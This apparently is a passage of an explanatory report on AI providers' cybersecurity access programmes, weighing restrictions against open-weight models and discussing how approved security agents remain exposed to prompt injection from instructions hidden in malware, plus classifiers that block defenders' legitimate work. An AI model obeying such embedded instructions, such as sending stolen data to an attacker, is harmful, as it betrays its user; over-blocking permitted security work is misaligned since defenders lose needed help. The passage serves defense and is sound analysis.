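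Foreign defenders face a harder problem because a provider may have doubts about their country's laws as well as their identity. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable because an honest company may have to comply if its government demands access. But the Russian operation in Anthropic's threat report mostly targeted Ukraine's government, military and diplomats. A security company that mainly defends Ukraine's armed forces could therefore face extra scrutiny for serving the customers who most need its help.

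The US government's role in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access is useful because an attack on a power grid could harm many people, and a government may know things about an applicant that a company can't find out. But a foreign grid operator would need a review involving another country's government, and the US government showed in June that it can interrupt access. The practical effect is limited, since Anthropic thinks Defense Access is enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic is also working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

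### How long restrictions help

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Supporters of restrictions see this gap as time for defenders to find and patch flaws with the strongest models before most attackers have anything comparable. Critics conclude from it that restrictions merely postpone the danger, while defenders have requests blocked every day.

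Both are partly right. Half a year is long enough to patch a lot of software if the right people have access during that time, but strict safeguards make less sense once attackers can download a model that does the same work. The estimate therefore supports strict rules when a model is new and looser rules as open-weight models catch up. Because the estimate is an average, a closed model may keep its lead for longer on some tasks.

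The companies have moved in roughly this direction. In May, OpenAI expected to broaden access as verification and monitoring improved, and Blue now loosens safeguards on some older models but keeps them on the newest. Anthropic has made its classifiers less likely to block security work and extended its programme to Mythos. Starting strictly is sensible because a provider can relax a classifier later but can't undo an attack. The delay still hinders defenders, especially those investigating an intrusion during those first months.

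### Approval doesn't protect the agent from hostile text

Approving a user for an access programme changes what a model will do for that user, but instructions hidden in malware can still steer the model. Verified defenders may be at greater risk than most users, because they work with more attack material and their models refuse fewer requests.

The conditions on the two companies' main programme pages don't include protection against prompt injection. Anthropic covers its security requirements in more detail in a separate article and also asks managed-service providers to accept six security commitments, so either could include such a requirement. The published account rules deal mostly with outsiders taking over an approved account. Physical keys and short-lived credentials don't stop an agent from following an instruction in a file that the real user gives it.

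Anthropic's two upper tiers require controls on outgoing network traffic, which could stop a hijacked agent from sending stolen data to an attacker. Defense Access doesn't require them, although it is the tier for malware analysis and incident response. Requiring them there would protect agents better but add another burden for independent researchers.

OpenAI recommends that customers run security agents in isolated environments without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems, monitor the agents' actions, and enforce a defined scope. These are good defences against hijacking, but OpenAI presents them as best practices rather than conditions of access. It strongly encourages approved users of Codex to switch from full-access mode to one that checks risky actions before they run. Its onboarding guide goes a little further and lists human involvement in high-impact findings and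 fixes as an operating boundary.

Reduced safeguards could make a successful injection worse. If an ordinary model mistakes an embedded instruction for its user's request to attack a server, it may still refuse because the attack is harmful. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, so it would be much less likely to refuse.

Approval could also make hijacking less likely, because approved users who have fewer requests blocked might reach an easily hijacked fallback model less often. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against the stronger Shade attacker, every successful attack came through the older model that answered blocked requests. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of injection rates with and without approval, although providers could make one by running their existing tests on both kinds of account.

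Until they do, a security team should assume that an approved agent needs at least as much containment as an ordinary one. Anthropic advises customers to treat each tier like any other privileged access and keep it in a separate workspace, role or cloud account. A team can separate its agents in the same way, so that the one reading malware never runs with access approved for penetration testing.
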